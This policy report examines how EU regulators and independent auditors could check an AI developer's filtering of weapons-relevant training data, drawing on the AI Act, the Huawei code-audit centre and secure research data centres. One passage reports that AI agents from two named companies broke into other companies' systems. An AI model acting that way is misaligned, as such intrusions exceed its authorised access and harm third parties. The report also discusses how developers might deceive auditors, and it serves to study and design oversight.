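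The AI Office would find it harder to demand the whole corpus, because the confidentiality rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* allow authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary". A developer would surely argue that a request for ten trillion tokens exceeds that limit.

Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets programs send it queries) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

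A filter is software, but it runs before the model exists, so a developer might argue that "source code" in the Act means only the code that trains or runs the model. The Office could reply that it needs the filter to check the developer's documentation of its filtering. The Office probably has the better argument, because checking compliance is one of the two purposes of an evaluation.

Access to the corpus is a more difficult case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. It lists internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, but not training data. But the list is open-ended, and access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" (the developer). Some employees can open the corpus, so the Office could ask to do the same. The developer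 could answer that the regulation still concerns access to a model, and that implementing rules can't widen the law they implement.

### Inspections under the digital omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act but leaves Articles 78, 91, 92 and 101 unchanged. It gives the Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Under the new Article 75a, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also order a company to retain data and documents, which would stop a developer from deleting its raw corpus or rejected documents during an inquiry.

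These powers exist to enforce the rules on AI systems, whereas a duty to document training data falls under the rules on models. The Office may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation". That seems to include the model rules, so evidence found while inspecting a chatbot might support a case about its model. An American company probably keeps its corpus in the United States, which is a more practical obstacle, as it is for Italy's privacy regulator.

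The omnibus also lets the Office use Article 74(12) of the Act, which explicitly grants access to training datasets. But that paragraph covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and most of the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 or later. A developer could also cite it against the Office, arguing that if lawmakers had wanted to grant access to the training datasets of general-purpose models, they would have mentioned datasets in Article 92 too.

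| Provision | Filter code | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | A description of the filtering | Origin, size and selection of the data |
| Article 91 | Probably, as additional information | Probably samples and search results, but doubtful for the whole |
| Article 92 and its implementing rules | Arguably, as source code | Unclear |
| Article 74 | High-risk systems only, under strict conditions | High-risk systems only |
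| Article 75a | Relevant material at EU premises | Relevant material at EU premises |

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies.

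On 1 September the Commission said that more than 30 developers had received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of requests, one about the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a training summary.

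The requests that Mätzler describes are titled "Simple request for information", which may cause confusion. Under the new Article 75a, a company can decline to answer a "simple request", although it must not give a misleading reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction, and the Act allows fines for ignoring a request made under it. The Office would be wise to explain this in any letter about a filter.

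The Commission took a harder tone after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that by mid-October the Office was investigating both companies over the break-ins, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

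No known request or investigation concerns a weapons filter. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these rules or announced an evaluation under Article 92. It may be preparing for closer inspections, because its *Call for participants* for a workshop seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

### A doubtful filter, step by step

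Suppose a developer releases a model with systemic risk in Europe and writes in its technical documentation that its filter removed 95% of hazardous biology documents. The Office's staff then test the model and find it surprisingly good at virology.

The AI Office could begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which the Act allows but doesn't require. The Commission would then send an Article 91 request for the filter's threshold, its test results, and the logs for every data source and training stage. The Act sets no standard deadline for a reply, so the Commission would choose one, perhaps four weeks. The developer could ask for more time before the deadline if it gave reasons. Its lawyers could send the answer, but the company would be responsible for any errors.

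The developer replies with a recall figure measured on synthetic documents. It sends no log for a batch of scientific papers it added late. After consulting the AI Board, the Office decides to evaluate. In its decision, the Commission asks the developer to let inspectors run the filter on their own test documents and search the late papers. The decision must specify the tools, the components, the conditions of access and the time limit.

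The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging of what the inspectors do. This would help a great deal, because it could keep the developer from seeing the list of test papers. The newspapers' experts, by contrast, had to give OpenAI their files a week before using them.

The Commission could appoint outside experts, such as a virologist and a data engineer, from the scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider whether they have had contracts with this developer, or any other, in at least the previous 12 months. The implementing rules do not ban such contracts outright, but they could count against METR, Apollo Research and other groups with recent experience inside AI companies. The developer could object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails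 the Act's criteria.

The developer then hands over the filter code but refuses to open the corpus, arguing that training data isn't part of the model. The Commission could threaten a fine, but the Act penalises a failure to give access "to the general-purpose AI model", so the fine would depend on whether the model includes its training data. The developer would normally have two months to ask the EU's courts to annul the decision requiring access. It would still have to comply in the meantime unless a court suspended the decision.

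The Commission could avoid much of this argument with a second Article 91 request, asking the developer to run the search itself and report the matches. The Commission would get an answer sooner, but it would have to trust the developer to search the right data, and the developer would see the list of papers.

If the evidence showed that the filter catches 70% of the test documents and never ran on the late papers, the Commission could request under *Article 93* that the developer correct its documentation. If the evaluation raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission could also request safeguards, such as stronger blocks on biology questions. The article also allows it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A better filter wouldn't remove what the model had already learned from the papers, so the developer might offer extra safeguards now and a properly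 filtered successor. The Commission could make that offer binding and close the matter. In an urgent case, if it had initial evidence of a breach, it could keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

A developer could be fined only for breaching the Act, and a weak filter alone might not be a breach. The false 95% figure would be a stronger basis for a fine. *Article 101* allows fines for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act's rules or giving incorrect or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every breach it lists.

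Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer could also ask to see the case file. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts would normally get unredacted documents, under terms that forbid them to share the contents with their client.

This could expose the Office's secret list of test papers. The rules probably protect the list, because they exclude the Commission's own confidential information and internal documents from the file, but the Office should settle the question before it starts testing.

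The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

None of these steps requires the Commission to publish what an evaluation found. A developer could correct its documentation after a critical evaluation without its users learning about the filter.

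### Trade secrets and cost

Developers can raise the trade-secret objection against the Office too. The lawyer Maienza points out in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that an AI system's competitive edge often lies more in how a company trained it than in its source code.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a law under which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence, while the public gets only a summary. Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code, and requires the authorities to secure the data they obtain and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission must also assess an outside expert's security before appointing them. These duties reduce the risk of a leak but can't remove it.

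Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic functions of a system are proprietary. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify its confidentiality claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential.

The omnibus accepts part of industry's complaint about cost. Its preamble attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and slow national preparations, and the law postpones the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties for general-purpose models. Article 92 doesn't specify who pays for an evaluation, but the implementing rules forbid technical constraints that would seriously impede one, so the developer would probably have to supply a system fast enough for the search.

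This seems a reasonable burden for a developer that did filter its data. It has already run software over the whole corpus once, and it could reduce the cost of an evaluation by keeping good logs. A developer that filtered years ago and kept no index would have a stronger complaint, and the Commission could begin with samples.

### Whether the Office has enough staff

Christoph calls the Office "significantly underresourced". He notes that the unit for models with systemic risk is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess leading models. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus worsens the shortage by giving the Office more systems to supervise. Its preamble says the Commission should provide enough permanent technical staff, but leaves funding to the normal budget process.

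The Office's first month was more encouraging, since it sent requests to more than 30 developers. But checking the replies takes longer than sending the requests. Christoph compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had more staff and opened a case against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year.

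A few engineers and biologists could probably audit one filter, so a staff shortage need not rule that out. But a small unit would fall far short of doing the same for 30 companies, each with several models a year. The Office would have to choose the models where a failed filter could do the most harm.

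## The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The EU's AI Office does not appear to have inspected any developer's code yet. The fullest precedent for a confidential audit of a company's code is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers began inspecting Huawei's code in 2010. Huawei is a Chinese company that supplies equipment for phone and broadband networks, and the British government wanted to know whether this equipment put national security at risk. Huawei opened the centre that November under an agreement with the government. The company owns and pays for the centre, but the staff hold government security clearance and a government agency supervises their work. The reports about the centre are unusually frank.

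### Huawei's money and the government's supervision

The obvious objection was that Huawei would be checking itself. A committee of MPs raised concerns about the centre, nicknamed "the Cell", according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. After a review by the National Security Adviser, the government set up an Oversight Board in early 2014 to make sure the centre was independent and competent.

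*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) sets out the board's terms. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chairs the board, and a senior Huawei executive is the deputy chair. Other members come from government departments, Huawei's British company and the network operators BT and Vodafone. The board works by consensus, but if members disagree, GCHQ decides.

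The NCSC also controls much of the centre's work. It sponsors the staff's clearances and leads the appointment of senior managers. It approves the annual list of products to evaluate after discussing priorities with the operators and the centre.

Each year the NCSC reviews the centre's technical competence, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young separately audits its independence from Huawei's headquarters. The government pays for this audit, which covers budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning, Huawei's cooperation and the release of reports. The accountants do not judge the quality of the technical work.

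The accountants' findings were minor. In 2019, Huawei was late in fulfilling 8 of 57 requests for hardware or software, and one delay held up a review. Three reports on low-impact faults also reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators had formally received them, so the centre changed its software to prevent this. A year later, the accountants found that the letter in which Huawei gave the centre's managing director authority over money and staff had expired on 20 December. Huawei later issued a new one, but the centre's independence still relied partly on a document its owner had to renew.

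### How the engineers worked

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. Its new building had to satisfy both sides, so British security teams checked that it was secure enough for the work, and Huawei accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. Huawei was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks.

In a product evaluation, the engineers examined one piece of equipment on its own. In a solution evaluation, they used copies of real networks, which they had built in Banbury, to examine how an operator had combined several products. The products were too large and complex to analyse without automated tools, so the team wrote its own. The NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years, and the centre generally managed this.

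When the engineers found a fault, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a fault was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected themselves. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) discloses that they did this in 2019.

The public learned less than the operators did. When asked in Parliament about the risks of evaluating 5G equipment after operators had installed it, the government said that details of which equipment the centre had evaluated were "commercially sensitive" (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

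### Binary equivalence

A program called a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the set of instructions a machine runs. The centre's engineers read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If those binaries came from different code, the engineers would learn little about the networks even from a perfect review.

The remedy was to show "binary equivalence". The centre would build a product from the source code it held and compare the result with the version Huawei had released. The two did not have to be identical, but someone had to be able to explain any differences. This requires a repeatable build, in which the same code and tools produce the same result each time.

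The engineers first tried this in 2011 and failed because they didn't have all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the parts needed for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code, and it delivered it during 2017. The centre found that every new package contained more code than before.

Having the full code revealed another problem. Huawei and the centre tried to make repeatable builds for four products, but by the end of 2017 they had succeeded with only one. No operator could install that version at the time because it depended on other software versions that British networks didn't have.

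The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains the causes. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers were out of date and could produce different results from the same code. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. The NCSC and the centre decided that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process than to keep matching products one by one.

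The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, and Huawei promised equivalence for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The board welcomed this but called the work a "bespoke project", because Huawei was doing it specially for Britain rather than producing repeatable builds as part of its normal process. Verifying equivalence also does not assess the quality of the code.

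### The faults in the code

In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Some were elementary, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, and some had carried over from earlier versions of the same products.

One detailed study compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic, in four versions, as well as 304 partial copies. When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, a company has to repair every affected copy, and with so many copies it is easy to miss one. Huawei had cut the numbers to 6 full and 17 partial copies in the newer version, but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

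The engineers also counted how often the software used unsafe functions for handling memory. These functions don't check whether data fits into the space set aside for it, which can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory. Huawei's own rules required safer versions. But on one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the calls that copied memory were unsafe, as were 22% of the calls that copied text and 9% of the calls that formatted text.

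Reading the source code might not have revealed this. The engineers found lines that gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a programmer could appear to follow the rule while the finished software broke it. The board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

In June 2018, NCSC staff visited Huawei in Shanghai to see how it managed such components. Huawei presented its intended process and some evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC then chose OpenSSL as a test and asked for specific searches of Huawei's live development database. These showed that Huawei allowed an "unmanageable" number of OpenSSL versions in its products, including some with known flaws. The searches were more informative than the presentation because the NCSC had chosen the component and Huawei's engineers had to answer from the real system.

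### What "limited assurance" meant

The original agreement was meant to provide "reasonable assurance" that Huawei's role in British networks posed no threat to national security, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*. In July 2018, the board said it could provide "only limited assurance" that the centre and the operators had dealt sufficiently with the risks. It reached the same conclusion in 2019 and 2020.

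| Year of the work | Product evaluations | Builds matched | The board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 1, with work on others unfinished | Limited assurance, "no material progress" |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Progress on known faults, "no overall improvement" in quality |

The pandemic reduced the number of evaluations in 2020, because staff could do the sensitive work only inside the building.

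The board's verdict did not claim that British networks had become less safe, and the board thought operators could plan better because the centre had found so many faults. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the faults.

In a statement by its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, Huawei (2019) claimed the latest report confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors", meaning hidden ways in. The report doesn't support that claim, because the NCSC was giving its opinion about the cause of the faults the centre had found, and the centre couldn't yet confirm that it had read the same code that British networks were running. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating an audit that found no hazardous documents in a sample as proof that the corpus contained none.

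### Repairs and the 2020 ban

The centre could find a fault but could not make Huawei fix it. In 2016 it wrote a report on many of the build problems, and Huawei rejected the findings. Two years later the centre found the same problems across Huawei's product lines.

The board then asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei's plan mostly described its existing processes and their intended results, and the NCSC and the operators found it unacceptable. Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board considered this little more than a budget without details of what the money would buy.

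The NCSC had somewhat more influence. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and the NCSC told Huawei to patch them, rewrite the code responsible and redesign the product's security. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but in doing so added a command that could switch off some of the product's protections. It rewrote only part of the code. By the end of 2020 it had fixed all of these vulnerabilities, and the centre had checked the rewritten part again.

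Huawei was better at repairing specific faults than at changing how it worked. For example, many of its circuit boards used an old operating system whose supplier was about to end normal support. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter to deal with.

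Years of critical reports did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020, the government instead set conditions for using high-risk suppliers, which for Huawei included the centre's continued work. On 14 July, it changed course and announced that operators would remove Huawei's equipment from British 5G networks by 2027.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) attributes that change mainly to American sanctions, though the board had no input into the policy decisions. In May 2020 the United States tightened its controls on products made abroad with American technology. Huawei was already replacing American components, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products, so it advised operators to stop buying those products. So doubts about whether the centre could keep doing its job contributed to the ban, but the centre's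 findings about poor engineering do not seem to have caused it.

The sanctions also delayed deliveries of testing tools and equipment to the centre, which was on an American trade blacklist because it was part of Huawei's British company. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but still belonged to the Huawei group.

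### Since 2021

The government does not appear to have published a report on the centre since 2021. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to shelve publication, according to a Telegraph story cited in City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The trade publication Total Telecom reported in *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* that work was continuing in Banbury but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the annual report.

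The company that holds the centre still exists. It has filed full accounts for 2024 and a routine statement dated December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. Endole's *Huawei Technologies UK Co Ltd* shows that it shares three directors with Huawei's main British company. These records do not show how many products the centre still evaluates. The July 2020 advice probably left it with fewer new products to evaluate, as the board had predicted.

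Publication had been one of the best features of the arrangement. The board, including its Huawei members, had unanimously approved reports that criticised the company severely, and from 2018 to 2021 it decided each time that it did not need a confidential annex. Readers got figures without seeing any of Huawei's proprietary code. But if a minister could decline to publish the reports, a law on AI audits should require publication and set a deadline.

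### Applying the model to a weapons filter

A developer could pay for a similar centre to inspect its filtering pipeline, with a government body such as AISI choosing the work and vetting the staff. The separate audit of the centre's independence is also worth copying. An accounting firm doesn't need to know any virology to check whether the developer delayed handing over data or saw a report early, while scientists can judge the technical work.

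The missing source code is the clearest warning from Banbury. Huawei's team may have thought it was sending what its British customers needed, but as a result the centre reviewed incomplete code for years. A developer could just as easily give an auditor the filter for web pages and forget the separate pipeline for scientific papers. The auditor should ask for access to the whole code repository and the records of every training stage, and should choose its own searches on the live system, as the NCSC did in Shanghai.

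Auditors would also have to test what the filter does rather than rely on its name, because a step called "remove_cbrn" would remove nothing if an engineer had set its threshold too high.

Binary equivalence has a fairly close counterpart in filtering. An auditor could rerun the filter on the raw data and compare the result with the filtered corpus the developer kept. *Deep Ignorance*'s filter took about a day and a half on 80 chips. If that run covered roughly the 550 billion tokens its models trained on, ten trillion tokens would take about four weeks on the same hardware, or less time with more chips. Small differences in calculation might push a few borderline documents across the threshold, so the auditor would have to accept mismatches that the developer could explain. A match would confirm which filter produced the corpus, but linking that corpus to the released model would require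 other evidence.

The developer would need to have kept the raw data, the exact version of the classifier and its settings. Huawei's experience suggests that keeping them from the start is much easier than reconstructing them later for an inspector.

The size of a corpus is a harder problem. A few engineers may be able to read a filter in full, but nobody can read trillions of tokens, and software tools can't determine whether a borderline biology paper is hazardous. Huawei's engineers had also broken written rules that the centre could check, whereas an auditor of a filter would first need an agreed definition of hazardous data.

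A corpus also changes with every training run. The centre faced a similar problem in 2019, when it had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software for four operators, which multiplied its work. Network equipment stays in service for years, so an evaluation every two years could still be useful, but AI developers replace their models much faster. An audit centre could reuse what it learned about a developer's pipeline for the next model, but it would have to measure the remaining hazardous data again each time.

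The timing of an inspection matters more for a model than for a base station. Huawei could patch a faulty product after an operator had installed it, but a developer with a faulty filter might have to retrain the model, which would be expensive. The inspection should therefore start before pretraining, when the developer may be able to correct a mistake just by running the filter again.

BT and Vodafone also had a strong reason to act on the centre's reports, because they depended on Huawei's equipment and would have suffered if it failed. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers has much less reason to care whether the underlying model contains too much knowledge of virology, so market pressure would probably be weaker. A government would have to apply the pressure itself, perhaps with a rule based on the NCSC's advice of July 2020. The NCSC advised operators not to buy the new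 products because it doubted that anyone could check them well enough, and it did so without waiting to find a dangerous flaw.

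## Secure research data centres and the Five Safes

The few dozen engineers in Banbury could read all of Huawei's code, whereas statistical agencies give thousands of outside researchers narrower access to confidential records about people and businesses. Researchers can analyse the records inside an agency's own system, but can take away only results that staff have checked, such as tables and charts. An auditor could search a training corpus in much the same way, without removing any of the text.

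### The five questions

The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) developed the usual framework for this in 2003, while planning a secure facility for academics. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), the framework began with four parts, gained a fifth by 2008 and became known as the Five Safes in the early 2010s. In *The ‘Five Safes’*, Ritchie reduces each part to a question. The table pairs these questions with what the ONS does in its Secure Research Service.

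| Part | Question | ONS practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Ethics and feasibility checks, then approval by the data's owner and the UK Statistics Authority |
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted? | Training and accreditation |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Approved rooms and connections, with constant monitoring |
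| Safe data | Could the data itself reveal someone's identity? | Removal of identifying details |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal it? | Staff checks before anything leaves |

Ritchie treats safety as a scale, so a data holder can relax one control if the others are strong enough. If an agency puts a dataset on the open internet, it has to anonymise the data fully because it can't control who uses it. In a secure facility it may only need to remove direct identifiers such as names.

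An audit for hazardous data would be at the far end of this scale. Making the corpus safe beforehand would mean removing the passages the auditor needs to find, so nearly all the protection has to come from the other four parts.

### Accreditation, sworn status and locked rooms

ONS researchers work in safe rooms in Hampshire and south Wales, or in SafePods, small secure rooms mostly at universities. They can also access some datasets from an approved office or home. They may use a phone only to receive log-in codes, and may not connect from abroad. The ONS can suspend anyone who breaks the access rules.

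In July 2026 the ONS had 868 current projects, 254 of which had started in the previous twelve months. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) puts the number of accredited researchers at over 6,000, with about 1,900 active at any time. According to the ONS, the median project in the year to September 2026 took 50 working days to get approval, and the median wait for data after that was 17 working days. In an undated bulletin, the ONS told researchers that checking and clearing results had recently taken about 15 working days on average.

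An auditor with two or three weeks before a model's release could not wait that long. But the ONS accredits researchers separately from their projects, and an AI audit scheme could likewise vet its auditors long before a particular model was ready.

The United States has a network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure sites where researchers analyse restricted government data. Researchers must first pass a background investigation, give fingerprints and obtain "special sworn status". ARDC, the centre in Atlanta, warns them that wrongful disclosure is punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Some projects must also benefit the Census Bureau's own data programmes, according to *The Researcher Handbook* (2024).

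An auditor who breaks a developer's confidentiality agreement mainly risks being sued. A law that gave auditors sworn status would add a personal criminal penalty, which might make developers more willing to show them dangerous text.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY is stricter still, because its users never see an individual record. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built it for COVID-19 research on the family doctors' records of more than 58 million people in England. The records stay on the servers of the companies that already manage them for doctors, and researchers send their code there, an approach called code-to-data analysis.

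According to the Bennett Institute (2025), once NHS England has approved a project, the researcher writes code on an ordinary computer and tests it on dummy data, which OpenSAFELY generates at random to resemble the real records. The researcher then submits the code, and OpenSAFELY runs it on the real records inside the secure environment, where the researcher can view the resulting tables, graphs and error logs with a tool called Airlock.

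A researcher who wants to take a result out must request its release. At least two trained people then check that it could not identify anyone. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* allows only aggregated figures with small numbers suppressed, since a count of one or two in a small group could identify a patient.

A public log shows who ran code on the records and when, and who released the results. The code also becomes public, though researchers can delay this for up to a year.

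By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the service for over 200 projects, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). In February, it opened to research on subjects other than COVID-19 (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news*, 2026).

Recent leaks from UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, show the risk of letting researchers take data away. In March 2026, UK Biobank confirmed that researchers had sometimes put participants' data online by accident. One dataset contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). Separately, data that UK Biobank had supplied to three academic institutions appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site. Becaris Publishing's *UK Biobank data breach raises renewed questions safeguarding secondary health data* reports that the site removed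 the listings and that there was no evidence of a sale.

UK Biobank suspended the three institutions. It is also moving researchers to a platform that prevents them from downloading individual participants' data, which an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered the most important change. The case for preventing downloads is even stronger for weapons-relevant papers, because suspending an auditor would not recover a leaked copy.

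### A house of cards?

*Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020), the best-known critique of the framework, argues that the Five Safes has no objective standard, so an organisation can declare its data safe when people could still be identified from it. The paper also objects that the framework does not favour strong technical protections such as differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to results to hide any one person's contribution. Its third criticism is that the framework encourages organisations to assess risk once, although people's motives and the other data available to an attacker change.

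Their most serious objection is that the five parts depend on one another. Someone working remotely can record the screen, for example, so a secure connection protects little if the person using it is dishonest. Supporters have compared the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which raising one slider can compensate for lowering another, but Culnane and colleagues think it is more like a "house of cards".

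Green and Ritchie call part of this criticism a straw man, because the framework never treated "safe" as an absolute standard. They also defend its lack of numerical scores, because any estimate of risk depends on subjective guesses about who might attack and what they already know. They concede that organisations can use the framework as a box-ticking exercise. One British government body describes itself as "Five Safes compliant", a label they call meaningless.

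This fairly answers the complaint about the word "safe", but not the house-of-cards objection, because Green and Ritchie agree that the parts depend on each other. For hazardous data, it would be sensible to set a minimum for each control, so that a strong control can't make up for a weak one. An auditor's security clearance, for instance, should not be a reason to allow access from home.

### A classifier sent into the corpus

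Suppose a developer has a filtered corpus of a billion documents, and an auditor wants to know how many hazardous ones remain.

The developer and the auditor would first agree on a project that let the auditor search every source and training stage for hazardous biology, but not for anything else. This limit would ease the developer's fear that an auditor might find pirated books, though a court could still demand the auditor's notes. American law protects census reports more strongly, because courts cannot admit them as evidence without the consent of the person or business that supplied them. A similar rule for audits would remove one of developers' best reasons for refusing access, but copyright holders would probably object that it also hid evidence of infringement.

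The auditor's team consists of a data engineer and two biologists, all vetted in advance. They work in a room on the developer's premises with no outside connection. The developer masks phone numbers and other personal details that the team doesn't need, but leaves the scientific text intact. It also supplies a small mock corpus in the same file format, much as Casper and colleagues suggested. The engineer tests the auditor's classifier on the mock corpus to catch programming errors before running it on the billion documents in the real one.

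The classifier flags 40,000 documents. The biologists read a random 400 of these and judge 100 hazardous. That suggests about 10,000 of the flagged documents are hazardous, with a 95% range of roughly 8,300 to 11,700. The classifier will also have missed some hazardous documents. If it caught 80% of those in the auditor's own test set, and the corpus resembles that set, the corpus contains about 12,500 hazardous documents in total.

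Only a few numbers leave the room: how many documents the classifier searched and flagged, how many the biologists read and judged hazardous, the classifier's recall on the test set, and the estimates with their ranges.

Existing services would not fully allow this. The ONS bans researchers from importing or exporting machine learning models. The export ban would suit an audit, since a model can memorise the text it was trained on, but the auditor must be able to bring in a classifier. OpenSAFELY accepts outside code but restricts it to approved variables. The equivalent for a corpus might be the topic labels the developer had already attached to each document, and an auditor who could search only those labels would repeat the developer's mistakes.

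The rule about small numbers would need to change too. A finding that three hazardous documents remain could be the audit's most important result, and OpenSAFELY might suppress it. But publishing that all three came from a particular archive would show readers where to find them. The auditor could publish the total and give the breakdown only to the developer and a regulator.

A log of every run would be very useful, because without one either side could try ten thresholds and publish only the most convenient result. Unlike OpenSAFELY's log, it would have to leave out the code, for the same reason that developers keep their filters secret. It could still show who ran each search, when and for what purpose, and the operator would keep the code sealed.

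### When the data holder is under audit

All these controls protect the data from the researcher. In a statistical centre the researcher can usually trust the data holder, since the ONS has little to gain from a particular result in a study of wages. OpenSAFELY's users also depend on the record companies, which make a fresh copy of the records each week for the code to run on, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). Those companies have no obvious reason to omit a diagnosis such as asthma.

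An AI developer has a reason to withhold from the auditor a batch of virology papers that its filter missed. Because the auditor's classifier runs on the developer's machines, the developer could also recognise it and change the results. Code-to-data analysis could make such cheating harder to notice, because an auditor who receives only counts is unlikely to spot anything odd. The biologists in the example would see 400 documents, but only from the copy the developer had provided. The newspapers' experts could at least open files themselves in OpenAI's inspection room.

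Output checking raises a similar problem. Its purpose is to prevent secrets from leaking, but a developer that controlled it could also use it to withhold an embarrassing number.

Even statistical agencies need outside approval for their own systems. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the ONS to process research data and can withdraw accreditation from a processing environment, a researcher or a project, according to its *Research Accreditation Panel*. A developer's inspection system should face at least as much outside scrutiny.

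The closest thing to a proposal for an AI version comes from a Google-supported project at the defence think tank RUSI. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of different kinds of access. They consider access to training data high-risk in two respects: it could help someone rebuild a similar model, and sensitive data could leak by accident. They recommend controls such as session logs, credentials that expire automatically, environments that block exports, and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that shield data from the rest of the machine.

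Hurel and colleagues draw on cybersecurity practice, but their controls would fit easily into the Five Safes. Their seven categories of security risk include theft, tampering and leaks but, like the Five Safes, omit the risk that a developer shows an evaluator the wrong data. A developer could therefore adopt all their controls and still deceive the auditor.

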